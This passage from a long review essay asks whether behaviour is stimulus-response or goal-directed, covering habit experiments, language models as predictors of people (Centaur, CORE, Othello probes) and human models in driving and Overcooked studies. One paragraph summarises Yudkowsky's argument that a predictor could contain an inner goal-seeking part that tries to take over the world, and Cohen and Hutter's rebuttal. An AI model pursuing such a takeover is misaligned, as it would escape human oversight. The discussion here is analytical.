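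Still, this is harder for a simple feedback model to explain than the rat's lever pressing. A controller with a target for money could easily respond to a win or a loss. To abandon a choice that has just won, it would also need to represent where each symbol leads and how often, and compare options on that basis, which is most of what a planner does.

### The search for human habits

The case for stimulus and response is stronger for things people have done many times. Adams, Dickinson and their colleagues found that extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever for food that had been made unappealing. Psychologists came to define a habit in these terms, as behaviour that a situation triggers whether or not the result is still wanted. The finding has limits even in rats. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Colwill and Rescorla,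 1985) reports that extensively trained rats still responded less for food that had been made unappealing.

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in 31 people, who pressed keys for snacks for either one day or three. Those who trained for three days kept pressing for a snack even after eating it until they were sick of it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of five attempts to produce habits in this way.

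| Task | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Earn points | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Earn snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

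Extra training made no reliable difference in any of the experiments. In the shock task, people pressed a pedal to protect each wrist, and then the experimenters disconnected one wrist's electrodes and told them so. Responses to protect that wrist fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other. This looks like good sense, though a behaviourist could point out that instructions are stimuli too.

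De Wit and colleagues did not conclude that people have no habits. Their participants kept pressing to some extent for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack tasks. The training may also have been too short, since one diary study found that an everyday habit takes 66 days to form on average. De Wit and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. People in a laboratory may pay too much attention for habits to show.

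Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's study also found that the amount of training had no effect, but many participants in both groups kept pressing for the devalued snack. The researchers suggested that one day was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that some people still wanted the snack. They replaced the food with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that one of these would now cost money. Of 107 students, 66 per cent clearly changed their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 with more training and 31 of the 55 with less. The students who changed least tended to dislike the devalued prize least. The same pattern appeared when the team reanalysed the two earlier datasets.

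The best evidence for human habits comes from experiments that limit how long people have to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four keys went with each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials and another for about 40. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the pictures. The heavily trained group pressed the old keys more often than the other group, but only when they had less than about 0.6 seconds to respond.

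In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested whether hurrying people would make the older test reveal habits too. They trained people for six days, then either swapped some responses or made one of the rewards worthless. With under half a second to prepare, people got 89 per cent of the unchanged responses right but only 64 per cent of the swapped ones. But when a reward had become worthless, they held back about 83 per cent of the time even at that speed, and having longer to think did not clearly help. Practice seems to have given them a strong tendency to press a particular key, but not much compulsion to press when there was nothing to gain.

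Other recent results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on people's own phones and found that longer training made them less sensitive to a reward's loss of value. But the most engaged players, who had practised most, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used another standard test after three days' training and found no sign of habits.

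A goal can also control a habit. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people press keys in a repeating sequence of twelve, mostly without noticing that it repeated. Occasionally, people could choose between two keys, one of which was rewarded more often. They relied on the sequence when it led to the better key and suppressed it when it led to the worse one. To predict their next key press, a modeller would benefit from including the habit but would also need to know what they were trying to get.

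### Doubts about habits, and about goals

Wagner and colleagues cite estimates that between a third and a half of what people do is habitual. Amitai Shenhav, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the share is so large. In *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis*, Hadi (2026) reports a talk in which Shenhav argued that even brushing one's teeth involves several aims at once and frequent interruptions. Nobody could have stored a response to every combination of aims and interruptions.

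Shenhav thinks that the brain may not represent goals explicitly either. On this view, people imagine a few things that could happen next and how each would feel, and move towards what would feel better. For example, someone giving a lecture hasn't planned to stay until the end but stays because walking out would feel terrible, and an observer says that they had the goal of finishing. In one study from Shenhav's laboratory, people listed their goals for the day and how they would feel about meeting or missing each one. How bad they would feel about missing a goal was a better predictor of whether they pursued it than how good they would feel about meeting it.

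An audience member asked whether this was just ordinary reward learning with feelings as the reward. Shenhav replied that the proposal requires only a forecast of the outcomes at hand, not a list of the best action for every situation. The proposal is still new, but if it is right, a builder could predict much of what the woman in the cold room does by modelling what she expects and how she would feel about it, and "wants 20 degrees" would be an observer's summary.

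### Plans copied from other people

Some people who think about AI have another reason to suspect that humans plan less than they appear to. In their view, people usually pick up separate patterns of behaviour from those around them, such as applying to university at 17, saving for a deposit or founding a company, rather than working out distant consequences and choosing the best. The patterns look purposeful because people who happened to follow useful ones did well and others copied them. Even a school-leaver who compares universities may be following a pattern picked up from other school-leavers.

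There is good evidence that people copy actions without checking their purpose. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box, and included a useless poke with a stick in the demonstration. When the box was transparent and they could see the poke did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left it out, but the children mostly kept it.

The claim can't be true of all planning. Nobody taught Adams and Dickinson's rats to stop working for food that had made them ill, and people have no custom to follow after an unlikely win in a game with Tibetan characters. But the consequences in those cases are seconds away, and the claim is mainly about months and years. A devaluation test for long plans would help to settle it. For example, it could examine whether a student who wanted a degree only for a job would drop out before anyone else did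 if employers stopped caring about degrees. If people tend to wait until their friends change their plans, copying explains more. Another useful test would be to give people long problems that their culture has no established way to solve, and see whether those who copy well do any better than chance.

People would still be planning even if they had learned to do it from others. A child can learn from a parent to ask "what will happen if I do this?" before acting. If the child then asks this in new situations and acts on the answers, the child is choosing actions for their expected results. Maxwell's teachers showed him how to write equations for small disturbances, but none of them had told him when a governor would settle.

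### Goals that nobody set

In every experiment so far, the researchers chose the goal. Adams and Dickinson chose sucrose, and Daw and colleagues chose money. Shenhav complains that researchers can avoid explaining where goals come from because their tasks supply them. Whether an animal presses a lever can show that it acts for an outcome, but a person could pass all of these tests without ever thinking up a new problem, let alone writing a theory of control.

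Researchers have begun to study how people invent goals, mostly by studying play. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz found that four- and five-year-olds go to needless trouble to fetch things when playing, but the same children fetch them efficiently when they just need the object. Their paper with Joshua Tenenbaum, *In Praise of Folly* (2024), argues that even silly or unachievable goals are useful, because a goal contains information about what would count as reaching it. A child who decides to cross the room without touching the floor has a reason to notice how far apart the chairs are, and can reject most plans before trying them.

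This partly explains how anyone finds the right equation without trying equations at random, a question Powers left open. Because Harold Black required a steady gain, for example, he could reject many circuits on paper.

Guy Davidson and colleagues represented human goals as computer programs in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025). They let people explore a virtual room full of toys and asked them to make up a game. They collected 98 games and translated each into a short program that scores a player, for example by adding points for every ball that lands in a bin. They trained a system to tell these programs from scrambled versions and used it to search for new games. People who rated the results couldn't distinguish the system's games from human ones, as long as the games were of a kind that some participant had also invented.

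The model produces goals it was never given, which goes well beyond pressing a lever, and it can do so without wanting to play. But inventing games is still simpler than developing control theory. The participants invented games because a researcher had asked them to, and a short program could keep the score. It would be much harder to write a program that awards points for understanding why governors surge, because Maxwell had to decide what would count as an answer before he could look for one.

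## Whether a predictor of human behaviour can produce new theory

Taylor claimed in 2019 that people who only responded to stimuli would not write a book about control theory. Nobody can build such a person to test the claim, but language models start out as predictors of what people write, and they now write fluently about control theory. That alone shows little, because their training text includes control theory textbooks. A better test is whether a predictor of people can produce a theory that its training text doesn't contain. If one can, we would still have to ask whether it is only responding to stimuli.

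### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with what a person actually wrote and computes a loss:

loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. To write new text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

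Training a language model to predict human text is a form of behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to copy recorded human actions without inferring goals. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so a language model is a stimulus-response model of the broadest kind.

Describing a model by its input and output leaves out how it gets from one to the other. It can't look up the answer in a table, because with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^94 possible contexts only 20 tokens long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The model has to compute its response, and the computation can include anything that lowers the loss. Suppose a text gives a railway timetable, then says that a woman has to be in Leeds by noon and will therefore catch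 the train at a certain time. The next token gives only the first step of a plan, but to predict it reliably, the model has to find a train that arrives early enough, allowing for the change at York.

In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The model never received a picture of the board, but its internal activity came to represent where the pieces were. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

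Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good enough predictor of people would contain a part with a goal of its own. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, very good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to attend to and think about, and those choices have to serve the goal of predicting accurately. Yudkowsky worried that this inner part would try to take over the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its actions affect only a computation that ends when the prediction comes out, so the simplest model it could form of its own actions would leave out the world beyond the computer.

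Their reply addresses the takeover and doesn't dispute the inner goal. Even so, predicting Maxwell is a different goal from Maxwell's own. A system trying to guess his next sentence isn't trying to understand governors, though it may have to represent someone who is.

### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about when a policy must contain knowledge of how the world works. The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal is a chain of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening the window, or a choice between such chains. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the odds of each action's outcomes never change, and that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.

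Suppose that for every goal with chains of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Then an observer can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, just by setting the agent goals and watching its choices. The observer's error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for an agent that can handle chains of 11 steps, and at most 0.07 for one that can handle 101.

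The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a sticky window opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The observer asks for the window to open either at most k times or more than k times in the next ten pushes, and the agent must commit to one of these outcomes with its first move. If k is 6, "at most" has a 35 per cent chance, so a good agent chooses "more than". If k is 7, "at most" has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent switches. Switching at seven shows that the window opens on about 70 per cent of pushes, and an agent whose policy contained no information about the window would have no reason to switch there.

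This result is stronger than Conant and Ashby's principle that a regulator needs a model. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby would count a policy as a model even if it did the same thing in every state. They also tested their method in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the model recovered from the agents was still accurate on average and improved as they learned to handle longer chains. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they see only in part.

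The theorem covers only agents that already do well at long goals, so it doesn't by itself show that language models must contain world models. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that must be met on the next step even if its choices give no information about the odds of different outcomes. Next-token training looks more like that case, because each prediction is scored on one token. The theorem starts to apply once a language model succeeds at a wide range of long tasks.

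Richens and colleagues add that their result shows that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also takes the list of states as given. Part of Maxwell's achievement was finding which quantities to follow when an engine surges, and an agent could satisfy the theorem even if someone else had already found them.

Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to find out whether it uses the information it contains. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes drawn in text. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes recovered several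 planned moves and a rough map that included the model's position and the goal. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the overall layout and more about the next move.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. People in Hardwick's experiment did something somewhat similar when they made a well-practised keypress after the experimenters had changed the rules. The model seems to plan, but also to have a tendency to go for keys. But OpenAI trained it with rewards as well as by imitation, so the planning may not have come from predicting text.

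### Predicting ten million choices

Language models learn from what people write, which is a small and unusual part of what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on people's decisions. They wrote out the sessions of 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what each one chose. The text contained about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and added new parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained only the new parameters, to predict only the tokens that stood for people's choices.

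Centaur was tested on the tenth of participants whose data had been kept out of its training. Its average loss on these people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

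Centaur also predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks it was trained on. Its training data included the two-step game that Daw and colleagues used, with a story about spaceships. In a version about magic carpets, Centaur predicted people's choices with a loss of 0.51, against 0.61 for a blend of the model-based and model-free learners. When Centaur played the game itself, some runs looked model-based, some model-free and some mixed, as people's do.

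*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique, objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for judging a first choice by where it leads. This is true of its design, but Centaur may have learned such a mechanism in training, as the Othello model learned to represent a board it was never given. Probes like those of Arghal and colleagues would be a better way to check than looking at the design.

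Other critics think that Centaur relies mostly on earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that it beat the specialised models even when they gave it no task, but did worse than the specialised models on some tasks when they removed the earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best. When they left only the list of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the tasks. When they removed only the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer J, it beat them on all four.

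Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. Its failure to answer J when told to is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the rest of the transcript still showed a participant who often pressed other keys, and anyone predicting that participant would soon stop expecting J. Centaur also did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does make some use of the task.

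In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks were not enough to refute the programme but did shift the burden of proof. Burr said that Centaur offers "behaviourist-style evidence" at best. Centaur's makers had not replied to Live Science's questions by publication.

Centaur has a more serious problem when it has to act on its own instead of predicting a person's choices one at a time. Suppose someone picks the left-hand slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the right-hand one 50 times. The rule "they will do the same again" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but a player who followed that rule would never switch machines.

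Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur choose between two machines that paid out 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and swapped the odds halfway through. In some runs, Centaur never switched machines. The original Llama adapted better when it played, although it was worse at predicting individual choices. The choices to be predicted in this test came from a simple learning rule, not from people. In another game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same game. Centaur also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data.

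This matters for invention because average accuracy mostly measures how well a model predicts what people usually do. Writing *On Governors* was more like the one switch than the 98 repetitions. A model could predict nearly everything Victorian physicists wrote and still miss the few pages in which one of them worked out something new.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that Centaur works nothing like a mind. According to Kritik Bakis's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news report from *Science*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that predicting people's behaviour doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. These criticisms count against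 Centaur as psychology, but the ability to recall 256 digits shouldn't prevent a system from inventing something new.

Two of Centaur's makers have since built a model whose workings are easier to see. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, call it CORE. It stores associations between cues and what came with them, in several layers of memory, and old associations fade. Each layer updates itself roughly like this:

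new memory = faded old memory + learning rate × (what came − what memory predicted) × cue

This is the same kind of correction as in the one-number model of the rat. CORE applies it to everything in the transcript, at several levels at once.

Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about seven million choices from 137 experiments. It has roughly a hundred-thousandth of Centaur's parameters, but it predicted people's behaviour better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. When they ran it on its own, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies had found in people. These included four of the six that concern planning, though it missed the pattern a planner would show in one of three two-step experiments. A version with only one layer reproduced 22 of the 67. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, where people rely on knowledge from outside the laboratory.

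CORE is probably the best evidence since the crossover model that simple error correction can account for a lot of human behaviour. But the 137 experiments it learned from recorded only presses of buttons that an experimenter had already labelled, and CORE predicts only those presses. None of the experiments could have recorded a participant doing something that nobody had thought of.

### Models that have never seen the answer

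Testing whether a predictor can invent something requires keeping the invention out of its training text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1860 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, so several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court cases. Its makers transcribed the pages with conventional text-recognition software because AI systems that read images sometimes add modern facts.

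Leaks of later text into a model's training data are hard to rule out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks TypewriterLM for them with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If the model correctly answers a question about an event after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text.

*Introducing talkie*, the model's announcement, proposes testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, including the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the abstract computing machine Alan Turing described in 1936. It also repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The programmer Simon Willison picked out this question, which remains open, as one of the project's most interesting.

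GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, is probably the nearest thing to an answer. Its developers trained it on old text and then on physics texts. Next, they rewarded it for reasoning about experiments that the physics of 1900 couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scores 0.58 on the developers' own physics test, and a later version scores higher.

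This falls well short of rediscovering quantum theory. The developers chose in advance experiments that the old physics couldn't explain, which is a large hint, and the task was to explain why that physics failed. They also trained the model with rewards, so the result doesn't test imitation alone. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a more strictly filtered version, the standard base model's training data includes some text from after 1900.

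No model of this kind offers a clean example of a predictor producing a major theory that it hadn't seen. A success would tell us far more than their failures do, which are only weak evidence that a predictor can't do this, because the models are small. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie had.

Taylor's example would make a good test. In 1932 Harry Nyquist published a general test for whether a feedback loop will settle, and in 1934 his colleague Harold Black published his feedback amplifier. Both publications came after Talkie's cutoff, while *On Governors* came long before it. An experimenter could describe an amplifier that howls when engineers feed its output back to its input, and ask Talkie for a way to predict when it will howl.

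### New proofs, and what produced them

Large modern models have produced mathematics that was not in any training text. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), called the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that the shortest route along the edges between any two corners of a flat-sided shape, in any number of dimensions, never gets very long. More precisely, the number of steps was supposed to be at most some fixed polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and sides. Opposite corners of an ordinary cube, for example, are three steps apart, and those of a d-dimensional cube are d steps apart. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who worked on the problem for decades, reported the disproof in *The Polynomial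 Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026), and the disproof has passed the proof checker Lean.

The other solution is a method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and constraints are all linear. The number of arithmetic steps the method takes doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data. If systems that began as predictors of text can do this, it's hard to argue that they only repeat what people have written.

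But the Hirsch disproof doesn't show what imitation alone can do, because prediction was only the start of these systems' training. Developers also give them problems with checkable answers, let them make many attempts and adjust them so that whatever led to a right answer becomes more likely. Suppose mathematicians solve a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of 1,000. A perfect imitator would succeed at the same rate, but if it made 1,000 independent attempts and a checker picked out any that worked, the chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent. With 5,000 attempts, it would be over 99 per cent. Training by reward also raises the chance of success on each attempt and can strengthen methods that no person has used.

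Skinner would have recognised this training as reinforcement, and it lends some support to his belief that reinforcement could produce a scientist. However, a history of rewards explains how a system came to work as it does, not how it works now. Evolution also works by variation and selection, and it produced animals that plan. Models trained this way often write out several approaches to a problem, work out where each would lead and drop the ones that fail. This looks much more like planning than like the bar-pressing of Skinner's rats.

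Proofs are also unusually easy to check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. Control theory needed both kinds of work. A checker could confirm that Maxwell's conditions follow from his equations, but not that it was worth asking whether every component of a disturbance dies away. People had already posed the Hirsch conjecture as a precise question when OpenAI's system received it. Most mathematicians also work on questions posed by others, but Taylor's example was the founding of a subject.

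### When a predictor stops being a responder

Whether any of this refutes Taylor depends on what "only responding" means. If it means that a system's output depends only on its input and its past, then language models only respond, and Taylor's claim is false because one of them has settled a famous conjecture. But Maxwell may well have only responded in this sense too, since his brain was a physical system that turned its input into words. Steiner had already made that point with the particle simulation, without any experiments.

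The claim is more interesting if a responder is a system that represents no goals and no expected outcomes. The evidence doesn't refute that version, because nobody has shown that such a system can produce new theory. The systems that produced the new proofs were trained to reach goals, and researchers who have looked inside similar models have found maps and plans. A predictor good enough to invent things would probably no longer be a mere responder, but nobody has yet tested this on a system trained only to imitate. The evidence also has little bearing on thermostats, because none of these systems works by holding a sensed quantity at a set point.

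If people call every predictor that invents something an agent for that reason alone, Taylor's claim becomes true by definition. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as planning inside a model. They could train a large model on text from before 1932, without rewards, and develop probes that reliably detect planning when it solves mazes or reads timetables. Then they could describe the howling amplifier to it. If the model worked out Nyquist's test and the probes detected no planning while it did so, Taylor would be wrong under that definition.

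If the probes found planning, a builder could no longer assume that a system lacks a model of people's goals just because nobody put one in. A system trained only to predict what the woman in the cold room does next might already represent the 20 degrees she wants, in a form its builder has never examined.

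## Whether attributing goals helps machines work with people

Builders can deliberately put people's goals into a model instead of relying on a predictor to learn them implicitly. This takes work, and the builders' assumptions about what people want may be wrong. To test whether this helps machines work with people, researchers have built robot drivers, cooks, game players and assistants that differ mainly in how they model their human partner.

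### Pulling in ahead of another car

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used a driving simulator to run what they believed was the first comparison of this kind. A robot car is in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A simulated driver is coming up behind. The robot can let him pass and then move left, but it gets further if it moves left in front of him, because he will slow down to avoid a collision.

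One robot used a model that attributed goals to the driver: making progress, keeping to his lane, staying on the road, driving smoothly and avoiding other cars. It used inverse planning to work out from his driving how much he cared about each. Another robot used a black-box neural network that predicted his movements from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan. A third had no model of him and learned by trial and error which of its actions earned the most reward.

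The goal model and the black box both started with recordings of the driver alone on the road. He had nobody to react to in them, so the black box predicted that he would carry on whatever the robot did, and the robot using it let him pass. The goal model represented him as wanting to avoid collisions, so it predicted that he would brake if the robot pulled in ahead of him, and the robot using it merged in front of him from the start.

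More data did little to improve the black-box model. Recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed showed only mild reactions. When the robot collected its own data, it never pulled in front of him because its model predicted no reaction, so the data never showed that he would slow down. The black-box model caught up only when the researchers added examples from a robot that had access to the driver's true rule, and it still needed about ten times as much data as the goal model. The robot without a human model needed several orders of magnitude more data than either and still did much worse.

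This test favoured the goal model, because the simulated driver chose the best plan for the goals the model assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver in eight ways. Some versions had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when a car came close. The goal model still did better when there was little data. With more data, the black box matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

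Some of this was luck. One version of the driver was aggressive and wanted to stay in front of the robot. The goal model wrongly predicted that he would slow down, so the robot, which planned only a few steps ahead, cut in, and this worked out well over the whole drive. Swamy and colleagues expect that a black box with enough of the right data will usually do better in the end. In an earlier task they tried, the robot came up behind a driver to get him to move over. Almost any prediction led to the right plan, so a better model of the driver would have made little difference.

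### Cooking with a copy of a person

The driving experiment involved no real people, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested their systems with 60 people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it.

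The researchers trained some AI cooks by self-play, or practice with copies of themselves. Self-play had produced champions at Go and other competitive games. In those games, an AI that expects perfect play from a human opponent can only gain from the human's mistakes. In a cooperative game, a human partner's mistakes lower the AI's score too. Carroll and colleagues give an example where the AI counts on its partner to choose an option worth 8 points to both of them. When the partner chooses differently, both get 1.

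Other AI cooks practised with a behavioural clone, a network trained to predict a player's next action from the current situation. The researchers trained it on recordings of about 16 games between people in each kitchen. Each person in the study then played with one kind of AI cook. In three of the five kitchens, people with a clone-trained partner scored higher than people with a self-play partner. In the other two, where the clone imitated people poorly, they scored about the same as people with the better self-play partner.

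The clone-trained cooks seemed to adapt better. In one kitchen, the clone-trained cook had learned to use both pots, whereas the self-play cook used only the top one, so it waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one.

A clone's mistakes can compound the longer it acts on its own. Suppose a clone goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps in familiar situations. If it recovers every time, it makes 0.2 mistakes on average in 20 steps. But if a mistake takes it into a situation its training data doesn't cover, and it goes wrong at every step from then on, the average is about 2. In the worst case, mistakes grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

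Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the clone helped only by exposing the AI to more varied situations, whether or not it resembled a person. But Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed how much variety alone could do in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 cooks separately by self-play and saved a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. This gave them 96 practice partners, from complete beginners to experts, without recording anyone.

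They then trained a new cook with all 96 and tested it with 114 people. People delivered more soup with this cook than with one trained with clones, and they preferred it as a partner. When the researchers left the partly trained partners out of training, the new cook delivered only 4.7 soups per game with a cloned stand-in for a human, down from 10.6. But Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games in each kitchen and divided these between two clones for training, so better clones might have narrowed the gap between the two cooks.

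This is weaker evidence than it looks for leaving people out of the model altogether, because all 96 partners were learning to earn the game's reward, and the people in the study had read instructions telling them to do the same. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't infer what people prefer.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how this can go wrong. In its version of the game, onion soup is quicker to make, but a player who dislikes onions may insist on cooking tomato soup. An AI that has practised only with efficient onion cooks spoils that player's tomato soup. The paper's remedy is to add practice partners with different preferences, so the builder still has to consider what people might want.

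Other researchers tried to get more from a small amount of human data. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) starts its human models from optimal play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated cooks to generate varied partners, then adjusts the model with recordings of people.

### Predicting players who think ahead

Clones of strong players have a different problem, which is that they can play worse than the people they copy. Maia, the best predictor of human chess moves in 2021, was a set of networks that each learned from about 10 million online games between players of similar ratings. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 played clearly worse than they did, except in very fast games, which leave little time to think. It seems to have learned their intuition but not their planning.

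Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added planning to the clones. Their program looks ahead for good moves but pays a penalty for straying from what the clone would do. In simplified form:

probability of a move ∝ clone's probability × e^(value/λ)

The value is the program's estimate of how well the move will turn out, and a larger λ gives the clone more weight. Suppose the clone gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 40 per cent, while the search estimates the chance of winning at 0.5 after A and 0.6 after B. If λ is 1, the probability of B rises only to 42 per cent. At 0.1 it rises to 64 per cent, and at 0.01 the program almost always plays B.

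The table shows how often the clones predicted the move a person played, with and without search. The figures with search use the setting that worked best for each group.

| Players | Clone alone | Clone with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

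The improvements were small, but in chess they grew with the players' skill, as one would expect if stronger players plan more. The effect on playing strength was much larger, and at good settings the clone with search won more than 85 per cent of its games against the clone alone. Giving the search too much freedom made the predictions worse. At the extreme setting, accuracy for the 1900-rated players fell to 52.4 per cent, because the program began to play good moves that people would miss.

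Jacob and colleagues also tried the method on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, in a version without messages between players. Search raised the clone's average score by a factor of 1.4. The predictions were no worse with search, but they did not clearly improve.

### Helping to build an unknown house

The rules of chess define the players' goal, but an assistant often has to work out the goal while it is helping. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the building game Minecraft. A person starts building a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant can't go through them one by one.

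The researchers built eight simulated people for the assistant to help during training. Two were planners that had learned to finish the house as efficiently as possible. Three were clones trained on recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, and the other three combined the clones with search, using Jacob and colleagues' method. The table compares real people with both planners, the most accurate clone, and the most accurate combination of clone and search. The loss measures how poorly each model predicted people who were building alone, so lower is better.

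| Simulated person | Loss | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, trial and error | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Planner, with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
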